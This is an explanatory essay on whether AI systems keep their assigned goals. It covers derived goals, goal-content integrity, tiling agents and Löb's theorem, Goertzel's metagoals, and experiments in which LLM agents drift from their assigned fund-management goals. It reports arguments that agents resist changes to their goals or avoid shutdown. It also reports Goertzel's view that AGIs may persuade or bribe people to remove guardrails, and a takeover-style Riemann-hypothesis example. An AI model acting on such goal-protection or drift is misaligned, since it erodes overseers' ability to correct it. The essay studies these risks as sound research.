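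Such an agent can still be wrong. If the open door belonged to the linen cupboard next to the storeroom, the robot would turn back, find the storeroom locked, and have to set out for the key again. It would lose time, but it would still score outcomes as it did before, and the mistake would give it no new reason to like or dislike keys. In NARS, the mistake could give it such a reason, because desires there are themselves beliefs about consequences. However, the formula assumes fixed scores and doesn't show that a machine able to rewrite itself would keep them.

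Applying the formula takes an enormous amount of calculation. With ten options at each of six steps, the robot would have a million plans to compare. Yudkowsky treats the formula as an ideal for a real system to approximate, and subgoals as a shortcut that makes the approximation feasible. Even Deep Blue, which relied on brute force, evaluated chess positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces matter in chess only as a means to winning.

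### The cost of checking

NARS handles the open door differently. Suppose storing the blankets is an initial goal with a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9), and every belief involved has the truth-value (1.0, 0.9). Opening the door then has an expectation of 0.905, and fetching the key has one of about 0.865. When NARS next works on opening the door, it finds the door open and takes no further action on that goal. But fetching the key is now a separate goal, and its expectation no longer depends on the door. The robot may continue to the desk until that goal fades or loses its priority. It could also work out that the detour delays storing the blankets. If this evidence against fetching the key were as strong as the door goal's support for it, the expectation would fall to 0.5, and NARS would not pursue the goal if its threshold were higher than that.

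| Design | Does it still want the key? | What it has to store | What it has to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanly causal system | No, once it has updated the key's value | Predictions linking each subgoal to its parent | The value of each affected subgoal |
| Persistent goal without a reason | Yes, until it has the key or thinks it never will | The goal | Whether the goal is achieved or impossible |
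| Persistent goal relative to the door | It may stop | The goal and its reason | Whether the reason still holds |
| Truth maintenance | No | All justifications, including those of withdrawn goals | Everything that depended on the changed belief |
| Expected utility | It never wanted the key as a goal | Scores and probabilities | All the plans it compares |
| NARS | Possibly, for a while | A desire-value and a limited record of origins | Only what it selects to work on |

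Wang objects that storing and consulting these relations takes too much time and memory. Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle, since recording three immediate reasons for each of a million derived goals, at four bytes a reason, takes only 12 megabytes. The robot doesn't need to store each goal's full ancestry, because it can follow the links from one goal to the next. Tracing a goal ten steps back to an initial goal would require 30 lookups, which a modern computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second.

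This estimate leaves out the reasons for the beliefs, which could be far more numerous. A single belief can also support a huge number of goals. If the robot learns that the lifts are out of order, it may have to update thousands of goals at once, including many it would never have acted on.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine with fast processors could recheck all of a goal's parents before any major action with trivial computation. He claimed that a well-designed system would never be more than 1% slower than one that spreads desirability by association. He offered this as a challenge to sceptics, without any measurements. He proposed that the system save effort by using quick, local rules to invent a plan, then running one thorough check before carrying it out. It would also need to recognise which actions deserve a thorough check, as people do when they take more care over dropping a refrigerator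 out of a window than over opening a bottle of Coke. He admitted that an AI might be far worse than people at this.

The storeroom example shows a limit to his proposal. A thorough check before the robot set off would have confirmed that it needed the key, because it still believed that the door was locked. The robot can look up a belief quickly, but it may have to go to the door to find out whether the belief is still true, and faster processors wouldn't make that trip any shorter. It was lucky that its route to the desk passed the storeroom. If the route hadn't, all the designs would have sent it to fetch the key.

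### When the parent goal is someone else's

So far the robot has itself derived the goal of fetching the key. But suppose a nurse wants the blankets put away and tells the robot only to fetch the key. Fetching the key is then an initial goal for the robot, even though the nurse wants it only as a means. If the door turns out to be open, no design that makes derived goals depend on their parents will remove this goal, because it has no parent within the robot.

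Yudkowsky warns designers against giving an AI a goal without the reason behind it. In his example, an AI whose only supergoal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Its programmers wanted the proof for the sake of people who would enjoy having it, but they didn't give the AI that reason. He therefore wants the AI's chain of reasons to match its programmers' own. If they can't yet explain why a subgoal B matters, he says they should still present it as a means, by telling the AI that B leads to a parent goal A.

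The same problem arises between machines. If the robot asks a second robot to fetch the key and then finds the door open, it can drop its own goal, but the second robot will keep looking for the key. Levesque and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one driver leads another until the second knows his way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way himself, he has to abandon his goal, and nothing in their separate intentions stops him from speeding off without the other driver.

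Their solution is a joint commitment. An agent that privately discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new goal of making sure the other knows too. The first robot would then have to send a message before forgetting about the key. They assume for simplicity that the agents can always reach this shared knowledge, which isn't true in a hospital with a bad wireless signal.

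### Which failures dependence removes

A derived goal can diverge from its initial goal through a false belief, a change of circumstances, the loss of its parent, or a conflict in which it takes priority. Making derived goals depend on their parents works best against the loss of a parent. If the staff cancel the request for blankets, a truth maintenance system withdraws the goal of getting the key, and a cleanly causal system assigns that goal zero value. Ordinary derivation cannot lead either system to value keys for their own sake, because a derived goal gets all its value from its parent.

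In practice, some subgoals may persist for a while after they become outdated. Yudkowsky lists habit and delays in passing on changes among the causes. As an example of habit, he imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. The AI learns to begin its answer with "six", and when the programmer asks at 7:13, it answers "six-thirteen". To prevent this, he suggests that the system record where its shortcuts came from and cancel them when the subgoal behind them is dropped. He also considers a machine that has permanently completed a one-off task. It might fall idle, but if news of its success didn't reach every part of the system, it might instead lock on to a leftover subgoal and pursue it.

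None of the designs in the table prevents mistakes caused by false beliefs. As Yudkowsky remarks, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. The robot that chills potassium samples would chill them under every design, because the same false belief would lead it to conclude that ice was useful.

Dependence does help once the robot has corrected the belief. If the laboratory convinces it that cold spoils potassium samples, a cleanly causal system stops wanting ice for them immediately. In NARS, goals that the robot derived from the old belief may keep some of their support. Yudkowsky also wanted programmers to be able to correct beliefs directly, by making their statements count as strong evidence. In his example, an AI gives a 10% chance to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to say so 90% of the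 time if the claim is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. When it hears them say so, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

The result depends on how often the programmers make mistakes. If they endorsed one in ten false claims, the same statement would raise the probability only to 0.5. They also can correct only the errors they know about.

A change of circumstances is easier to handle, but only after the system notices it. Until the robot sees the open door, it falsely believes the door is locked, and making derived goals depend on their parents can't help. Afterwards, the dependent designs respond at once, whereas NARS may need more evidence against the goal of getting the key.

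Yudkowsky calls a subgoal that defeats its supergoal a "syntax error", because the subgoal has value only as a means to the supergoal. He allows that this could still happen if the system didn't look far enough ahead. But his argument requires a single supergoal. The hospital robot in the earlier example had four initial goals, and driving at top speed served three of them at the expense of the patients' sleep. If each goal counts equally and the choice of speed fully determines whether each is met, an expected-utility agent scores fast driving at 3 and slow driving at 1, so it wakes the patients just as NARS did.

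Making Friendliness the only supergoal doesn't avoid the conflict, because someone still has to decide how much sleep matters within Friendliness. Levesque and colleagues suggest that an agent could drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority, and that its priorities could change over time, but they leave this out of their definition. The dependent designs do have one advantage here. An expected-utility agent scores the final outcome rather than adding up separate arguments for an action, so it can't make driving fast more attractive by counting the same benefit twice. NARS might make that mistake if its record of the evidence was too short.

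### A key the robot may need again

Wang's other objection is that a goal may be worth keeping after its parent becomes inactive. The storeroom may be locked again tomorrow, and the robot would then need the key. Suppose that continuing to the desk now takes four minutes, but fetching the key later would take 20. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the key is more than 4/20, or one in five.

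An expected-utility agent can do this calculation too. If it thinks there is a one in three chance of needing the key later, it will fetch the key even though the door is open, and the key will still be a means to another goal. A truth maintenance system could record the possible future need as another justification. So an agent can keep a useful goal without making it independent.

The system can also suspend a goal instead of deleting it. Doyle's program could leave a goal out until its parent became active again. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Each intention has its own conditions for persisting and ending, and a separate level of activation, so it can be inactive and still be one of the agent's commitments.

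Wang can answer that a system under AIKR often doesn't know whether the chance is one in three or one in 30, and can't list every future use of a key. A robot that tends to finish its errands will sometimes benefit in ways it couldn't have foreseen. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this. He recommends leaving for the airport 30 minutes early even when the extra time looks wasted, partly because a traveller can't think of everything that might go wrong, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal. He keeps this rule even though a strict calculation from known risks might cut the extra time. But he justifies it by its results over many journeys, so the rule remains a means to catching flights.

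The two men therefore disagree less about whether a machine will sometimes pursue outdated goals than about how it should regard them. Yudkowsky would tolerate delays and shortcuts as long as the system, when it examined itself, counted an outdated subgoal as a malfunction. Wang considers it normal for a goal to outlast its parent in an intelligent system. Both robots might ask the porter for a key they don't need. If the porter told them that nobody would ever lock the storeroom again, Yudkowsky's would leave without the key. Wang's might leave too, if it found enough reasons against the key, but it might also have come to want the key for its own sake.

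## Whether a system would and could preserve its initial goals

Tying derived goals to their parent goals helps only as long as the system preserves both those ties and its initial goals. A machine that can rewrite its own code might change both. In his last letter to Wang, Muehlhauser explained why he expected an advanced machine to let its instrumental goals change but protect its final ones.

A system that tries to keep its initial goals may still fail, just as a woman who emigrates may be determined to keep her first language and still lose much of it over thirty years.

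### Why a system would protect its final goals

Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had built on Omohundro's work. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the transcript of a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a robot that only wants to play chess. Improving its own software would make it play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to try. But a change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro says the robot will therefore study itself closely before changing anything, because without such care even a system that loved books might end up burning them.

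Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Suppose someone offers to replace the hospital robot's goal of delivering blood samples with the goal of polishing floors. The robot judges the offer by how many samples will arrive, and it would deliver fewer if its goal were to polish floors. The satisfaction it would later get from the new goal doesn't affect this judgment.

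Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, and he lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change one:

- **Signalling:** Others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. A robot that nobody trusts to return borrowed equipment might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so.
- **Other people's preferences:** Someone else wants the agent to have different goals, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them.
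- **Preferences about its own goals:** It may have a final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
- **Storage costs:** Part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

Omohundro also mentions the storage problem, and credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent might start to value revenge for its own sake and let its enemies know, to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The paper calls such situations rare and artificial. But anyone who can switch a machine off can put it in a similar position by leaving it on only if it accepts new goals.

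In each of these cases, the agent changes a goal because the change serves its current goals, which fits Bostrom's reasoning. These cases still matter to a designer who wants a particular initial goal to last.

People often let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are. People sometimes even plan a change in their values, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Allport's young mother went through the same change without planning it.

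### Protecting a goal is a derived goal too

Wang never replied to this argument in the letters, but his theory suggests an answer. A system with goal A derives the goal of protecting A because it believes that keeping A will help to achieve A. Like any derived goal, protecting A has to compete with other goals, and the belief behind it may be false.

Competition matters even for an ideal expected-utility agent. Suppose the hospital robot cares only about delivering samples. An upgrade would let it deliver 2% more, but has a 1% chance of replacing its goal with one that leads to no deliveries at all. The robot should accept, because 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01, which is slightly better than staying as it is. If engineers offer it 100 such upgrades, one after another, it should accept them all. With independent risks, the probability that its goal survives is

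0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The goal has a 37% chance of surviving, in which case the robot will deliver 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2 times as many samples, so the expected number is about 2.7 times what it was. The robot had a reason to protect its goal at every step, but it knowingly accepted a 63% chance of losing it. It would have been more cautious if the new goal might have led it to destroy samples.

The robot in this example knows the risks, but a system under AIKR has to estimate them from its beliefs about itself, which are also incomplete. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is part of the world it has to reason about, and its models have to fit inside that world. The robot can't hold a complete, detailed copy of itself in memory and still have room to reason about it.

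A system that guards against hackers and careless upgrades would probably notice an attempt to delete a goal, but it may not recognize some other changes as threats. In NARS, a goal can lose its influence through ordinary revision, as successive new beliefs lower its desire-value, and the system sees each of these steps as learning.

### Whether NARS has final goals

The dispute also depends on which goals count as final. Wang classifies goals by where they came from and Bostrom by why the agent wants them, so the two classifications needn't match. When the nurse orders the robot to fetch a key, the robot gets an initial goal, but she wants the key only as a means to something else. If a robot has come to want ice for its own sake, its derived goal works as a final one.

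The comparison is even harder for NARS. Every desire-value refers to the desired state D, so NARS formally rates even its initial goals by what they lead to. D can't serve as the final goal either, because it only summarizes the system's current goals, so the system has no separate set of final goals to protect.

A NARS system could still derive the goal of preserving its current goals. If it had ten equally strong initial goals and firmly believed that each would benefit from this, the derived goal would reach an expectation of 0.989, for the same reason that acquiring resources did. But the system would have similar reason to preserve its derived goals, including mistaken or alienated ones. If the robot had come to want ice for its own sake, protecting its goals would make that desire harder to remove.

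In his letters to Wang, Muehlhauser said he believed that Bostrom's argument covered a very broad range of agents, including those under AIKR. Wang couldn't access Bostrom's paper but guessed that it made additional assumptions. His guess was reasonable, because Bostrom deals mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means and ends far better than people do, and he assumes that it has final goals it can identify.

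Against this, Omohundro expects every powerful system to end up with an explicit *utility function*, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome is, even if its designers left its goals implicit in a complicated program. He argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel. A system that examined itself would want to remove such weaknesses. On this view, a sufficiently capable NARS would turn itself into something closer to an expected-utility agent, and would then have final goals to protect.

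But Omohundro adds that the system would do this only if it didn't take too many resources, and under AIKR it may well take too many. Bostrom also sees no strong general reason for an agent to make its probabilities perfectly consistent. An agent that doesn't expect anyone clever to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by leaving some of them alone, and saves effort. Even if NARS did write itself a utility function, it would have to base the function on its goals at the time, which might already differ from the ones its designers gave it.

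### Proving that a successor will be safe

Suppose a system does have a clear final goal and wants to keep it. For the goal to have a 99% chance of surviving the million consecutive changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined, the risk from each change could be at most about one in 100 million. Engineers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to show by testing that a single change was that safe, and a proof would be far more convincing.

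Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves of building successors that resemble it, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A successor may be a new machine or a rewritten version of the agent's own program.

Suppose the hospital robot's current program, Old, takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal, G. It reasons in T, a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Old is considering whether to install New, a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. The notation □P means "T proves P", and b → G means "if New does b, then G comes about". The difficulty arises as follows:

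1. Old reads New's code and proves that New will do b only if □(b → G).
2. Old can't check all of New's future actions in advance, because New will find proofs that Old hasn't found.
3. Old therefore needs a general way to get from □(b → G) to b → G. In other words, it has to prove that if T proves an action will work, the action will work.
4. *Löb's theorem* stands in the way. For any statement P, if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P.
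5. If Old could take the third step for every possible action, T would therefore prove that every possible action achieves G, including disastrous ones.
6. So Old can't approve New, even though New has the same goal and the same standard of proof.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove P, which amounts to proving that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

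A pharmacist would face a similar restriction if she could check any single prescription but could not rely on the rule that a properly justified prescription is safe. She would have to check everything her equally qualified colleague wrote and could never leave him in charge.

The obstacle prevents Old from proving in general that New will choose actions that achieve the stored goal, though it doesn't prevent Old from proving that New's code contains the same goal. It would remain even if Old knew everything about the hospital and had unlimited time, so it is separate from Wang's reasons for doubt. Even the unlimited axiomatic systems that Wang exempted from his claim would meet this obstacle if they were to replace themselves with systems that reason in the same way.

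One way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its predecessor. If Old's theory includes an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, Old can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can't trust another system that uses T. A designer who wanted 1,000 generations would have to start with 1,000 such axioms, and each generation would lose one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this countdown, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. One method, *parametric polymorphism*, leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent can always approve another like itself and never finds that the number has run out.

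A simpler idea is to accept any successor that demands proofs and requires its own successors to do the same. A reader proposes this in the comments on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and asks whether never being able to improve their basic logic would be too great a drawback for the agents. Similarly, a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, would rather assume a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, as long as the system built on it could become very powerful. NARS already has something like this in its fixed inference rules. It also avoids Löb's obstacle by acting without proof, but this leaves it with no proof that its goals are safe.

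### Trust without certainty

An agent that only needs to be fairly confident in its successor doesn't have to prove that the successor is always right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But standard probability theory has its own problem, because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*). Such an agent could never be unsure of the 50th digit of π, because the definition of π settles it.

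*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses this kind of uncertainty. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and keeps improving those probabilities as it computes. Before calculating the 50th digit of π, the algorithm might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

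Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements by imagining a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. If the reasoner kept making a mistake that a fairly quick program could spot, a trader using that program could profit from it repeatedly. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a fairly quick program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that meets it has many other desirable properties.

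One of these is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor is given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90%, it assigns about 90% now. Old needed to show that whatever New proved was true, whereas a logical inductor needs only to expect its later probabilities to be roughly calibrated, which Löb's theorem doesn't forbid. Everitt and colleagues therefore credit the theory with avoiding the Gödelian obstacles to reasoning about improved versions of oneself.

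This brings the theory closer to Wang's conditions, because at any moment a logical inductor has done only a finite amount of computation and may be wrong about things it could eventually prove. However, its good properties hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A robot with an urgent sample can't wait for its beliefs to settle. Self-trust also concerns what the reasoner will believe, whereas an agent that rewrites itself has to know what its successor will do.

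In 2025, Demski and colleagues turned to decisions and sketched basic tiling results for expected-utility agents. *Tiling Without Omniscience* examines one assumption in that work, that the agent knows which action its future self will judge best. It shows that an error in this knowledge carries over into the result without growing. For example, if the agent can be wrong by up to 0.01 on its scale of value, a self-modification can look better than staying as it is by at most 0.01. For this apparent advantage to disappear, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and uniformly across the situations that its possible self-modifications would lead to. An open system would find this condition hard to meet. If the hospital robot rebuilt itself to deliver parcels across a city, it would face choices unlike any it had learned to predict.

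More recent work is closer to present practice. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research programme MATS, describes a project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

### Goertzel's metagoals

AGI researcher Ben Goertzel doesn't expect locked code or guardrails to constrain a human-level AGI. He thinks its adaptable parts would find ways around the fixed parts, or the system would persuade or bribe someone to change them. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he suggests giving the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals should change.

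His metagoal for stability tells the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before. If G(t) is its set of goals at time t, N is a fixed interval and d measures how different two sets of goals are, the system should ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), for some c < 1.

Suppose c is 0.6 and the robot's goals move by 8 units, then 4, then 2, halving each time. The goals will never move more than 16 units in total. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure d can also change, but their changes must shrink too.

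Goertzel uses the *Contraction Mapping Theorem* to argue that the system will settle down. The theorem applies to a function F that maps a space with no gaps to itself. If F always brings points closer together, so that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) for every pair x and y, with a constant c < 1, then F leaves exactly one point unchanged. Applying F repeatedly leads to that *fixed point* from any start. In Goertzel's version, each point is a probability distribution over the complete states of the system, and F describes how that distribution changes over a longer interval. He argues informally that the metagoal will make F a contraction on average.

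The inference has a gap because the metagoal limits how much one system changes from one moment to the next, while the theorem requires two systems to become more alike. For example, two robots' goals could start at 0 and 100 on some scale, and each could move up by 8, then 4, then 2, and so on. Both robots would satisfy the metagoal, but their goals would approach 16 and 116 and remain 100 units apart.

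If F really were a contraction, the result would be worse for a designer who cares about the initial goals. Every system governed by F would approach the same fixed point wherever it started, so a robot that began by wanting to help patients would end up with the same distribution of goals as one that began by wanting to harm them. The final goals would be stable but would not depend on the initial ones.

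Goertzel also expects random events to keep disturbing the system, so its goals would keep changing slightly. He thinks the metagoal would prevent unbounded drift, but it compares the system's goals only with its recent goals, not its initial ones, so small changes can add up. If each change moves the goals 0.01 units in a random direction, then after a million changes the goals will typically be about 10 units from where they began. A designer could instead tell the system to stay close to its initial goals, but Goertzel wants it to be free to develop.

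### Letting goals change slowly

His other kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing but limits how fast. One version requires that d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k, where k is the largest change allowed in one interval. This gives people time to notice a change, but it doesn't limit where the goals end up, since after 1,000 intervals they may have moved by up to 1,000k.

Here Goertzel relies on *Schauder's theorem*, which extends an earlier result by L. E. J. Brouwer to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. It guarantees at least one fixed point under three conditions, which he interprets roughly as follows:

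- **Compactness:** Every condition the system is likely to reach resembles one on some finite list.
- **Convexity:** A weighted average of two possible conditions is also possible.
- **Continuity:** A small change now leads only to small changes later.

The theorem doesn't show how to find a fixed point, so Goertzel uses approximate versions of it that repeatedly divide the space into blocks and select those likely to contain a near-fixed point. His AGI would similarly simulate many modified versions of itself and choose among them, using machine learning to narrow the search.

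Decisions often aren't continuous, because a tiny difference can determine whether the robot takes the lift or the stairs. Goertzel avoids this problem by working with probabilities, which may change smoothly even when individual decisions don't. But this makes a fixed point less informative about goals. Suppose the robot tosses a coin every Monday to decide whether patients' sleep or fast deliveries will be its main goal. The probabilities are the same every week, so the distribution is stable even though the goal keeps changing. Even without a metagoal, any machine with a finite number of states has a stable distribution if its chances of moving between states stay the same.

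### The metagoals under insufficient knowledge and resources

Those chances don't stay the same for a system under AIKR. Both theorems assume a fixed F, but F depends on the tasks and events the system meets as well as on its program. New kinds of task can arrive at any time, so the F that describes the robot in a quiet ward may not describe it during an epidemic.

Goertzel lists seven ways his argument for stability could fail, and AIKR makes several of them more likely. The system may spend too little effort on the metagoal, because urgent tasks also need its time. The measure d may miss important differences, because a system with limited knowledge can't be sure which differences are important. Later self-modifications may also weaken the metagoal's influence.

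Rare disasters are another of the seven. Suppose the difference between two versions of the robot halves in 99 intervals out of 100, but grows a hundredfold in the other. On average, each interval multiplies the difference by

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.5,

so the expected difference grows even though it nearly always shrinks. A robot that had been running for only 50 intervals might well never have seen the bad case, and would think that its goals were converging.

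Searching through simulated versions needs even more resources. Goertzel says it would suit a mind that has them in abundance, but that people and the first AGIs will have too little computing power to do it directly. He considers step-by-step stabilisation more practical for them. He also argues that the search would fail unless the system remained simple enough to understand itself. That simplicity would help against false beliefs about its own code, but less against false beliefs about the hospital.

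Goertzel calls his mathematics semi-formal and seeks to bias a system's development rather than guarantee it. He also proposes hybrid metagoals that relax the limits on goal change when a system's ordinary goals go badly unmet for a long time, or when it can't otherwise survive or grow. A hospital robot with such a metagoal would be freest to change its goals during a crisis, when the hospital would probably most want it to keep them.

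### Judging a change by what follows it

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Charles L. Wang and two colleagues, 2025) shows that a self-modification can improve an agent's performance and still damage its capacity to learn reliably. This can happen when the agent is able to make its models more and more complex, because a very flexible model can fit everything the agent has seen and still be a poor guide to anything new. The paper's general guarantees of learning hold only if there is a limit on the complexity of the models the agent can reach by modifying itself. Its numerical experiments compare agents that accepted any change that looked useful with agents whose changes had to pass two checks designed to preserve learning.

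Such a change could undermine the hospital robot's initial goal without changing it. The robot might keep its goal of delivering usable samples but give itself a model that fits all its past deliveries perfectly. If that model then failed on a new kind of test, the robot would derive goals that don't lead to usable samples.

Programs that rewrite their own code already show how hard it is to judge a change in advance. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, Wenyi Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own codebases. Earlier methods favoured versions that scored well on programming tests, assuming these would also lead to better versions later. The researchers found that a version with a high score does not always have high potential for further improvement, so they estimate that potential from how well its descendants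 perform. A system that wants to protect its goals faces the same difficulty, because it has to approve a change before any descendants exist.

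## What present AI agents show about assigned and derived goals

Most of the AI agents that companies now use run on large language models, as do coding agents that rewrite their own programs. These models learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it work through a task in many steps. Researchers can give such an agent a goal and record what it does a hundred steps later.

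### Which goals count as initial

If the hospital robot ran on a language model, its goals would come from several places. The hospital would write the robot's standing instructions in the *system prompt*, a text the model receives before anything else. A nurse's requests would arrive later as ordinary messages. The company that made the model would already have trained it to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm. During a delivery, the robot would also set goals of its own, such as finding a working lift.

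The system prompt and the nurse's requests clearly give the robot initial goals in Wang's sense. The trained dispositions arguably count too, since they resemble an animal's innate drives. But the company never gives the model a complete list of them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the company may not know exactly what it has taught. The goals the robot sets during the delivery are derived.

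The agent can take into account only what fits in its *context window*, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. The model itself normally doesn't change while the agent works. Unlike NARS, the model has no list of goals for an engineer to inspect, and the agent can act on a different goal even when the exact words of its assigned goal are in its context window. Researchers therefore have to judge the agent's dominant goal mainly from what it does.

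### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents in a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they told each agent to manage the fund either for the highest profit or for the lowest carbon emissions. In each simulated quarter, the agent bought and sold shares. Some shares served profit and others low emissions, so the agent couldn't pursue both goals with the same money.

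The researchers then put pressure on the agent to follow the other goal. An agent with instructions to cut emissions, for example, read news of competitors' success and emails from investors who wanted higher returns. None of these messages ordered it to change its goal. The researchers measured *goal drift*, the agent's departure from its assigned goal, by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

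GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative result counts as 0.

Arike and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the researchers added that this was the agent's only goal. Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to the agents' training. For example, an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand.

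Another experiment more closely resembles goal alienation. The agents first had to pursue profit as a temporary means to cutting emissions, for instance until the fund was worth $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions and sell the polluting shares. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

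An agent that keeps seeking profit after it should have stopped resembles the hospital robot that fetches ice for samples it no longer carries. But the researchers gave the agent the temporary goal, the reason for it and the condition for dropping it, so their experiment tests only whether an agent drops such a goal at the right time. It doesn't show what goals an agent would derive on its own.

### Imitation or belief

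The system prompt's distance back in the text doesn't alone explain the agents' drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one long, meaningless message of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case.

A second possible explanation is that the agents were copying their own earlier behavior. Language models tend to continue the patterns in a text, and by the end of the profit phase the text contained many examples of buying for profit. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings but kept the messages it had received. The more random strings the text contained, the more the agents drifted. Arike and colleagues conclude that this *pattern-matching* is the main cause of the drift, but they call the test only suggestive because most of its correlations weren't statistically significant.

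They also had two models continue each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either.

If pattern-matching is the cause, the agents copied their past behavior rather than reasoning from a false belief to a bad goal. They were more like Allport's rats, which kept using a long route after learning a shorter one, than like the woman who overwaters her plant. Better information can correct a false belief, but an agent that copies its past may instead need fewer bad examples in its context window.

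After runs that combined the temporary goal with outside pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its assigned one in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The conflicting answers could reflect a real change of goal, but they could also be imitation, because an agent writes its answer as a continuation of the text of the run.

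### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated drift from what the fund held at each step:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

AI agents managing a fund had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages urged them to protect the environment. A fund with 70% of its budget in shares that served the assigned goal and 30% in other shares would have a drift of 0.3. GPT-4o mini drifted, but drift in every newer model stayed at or close to zero.

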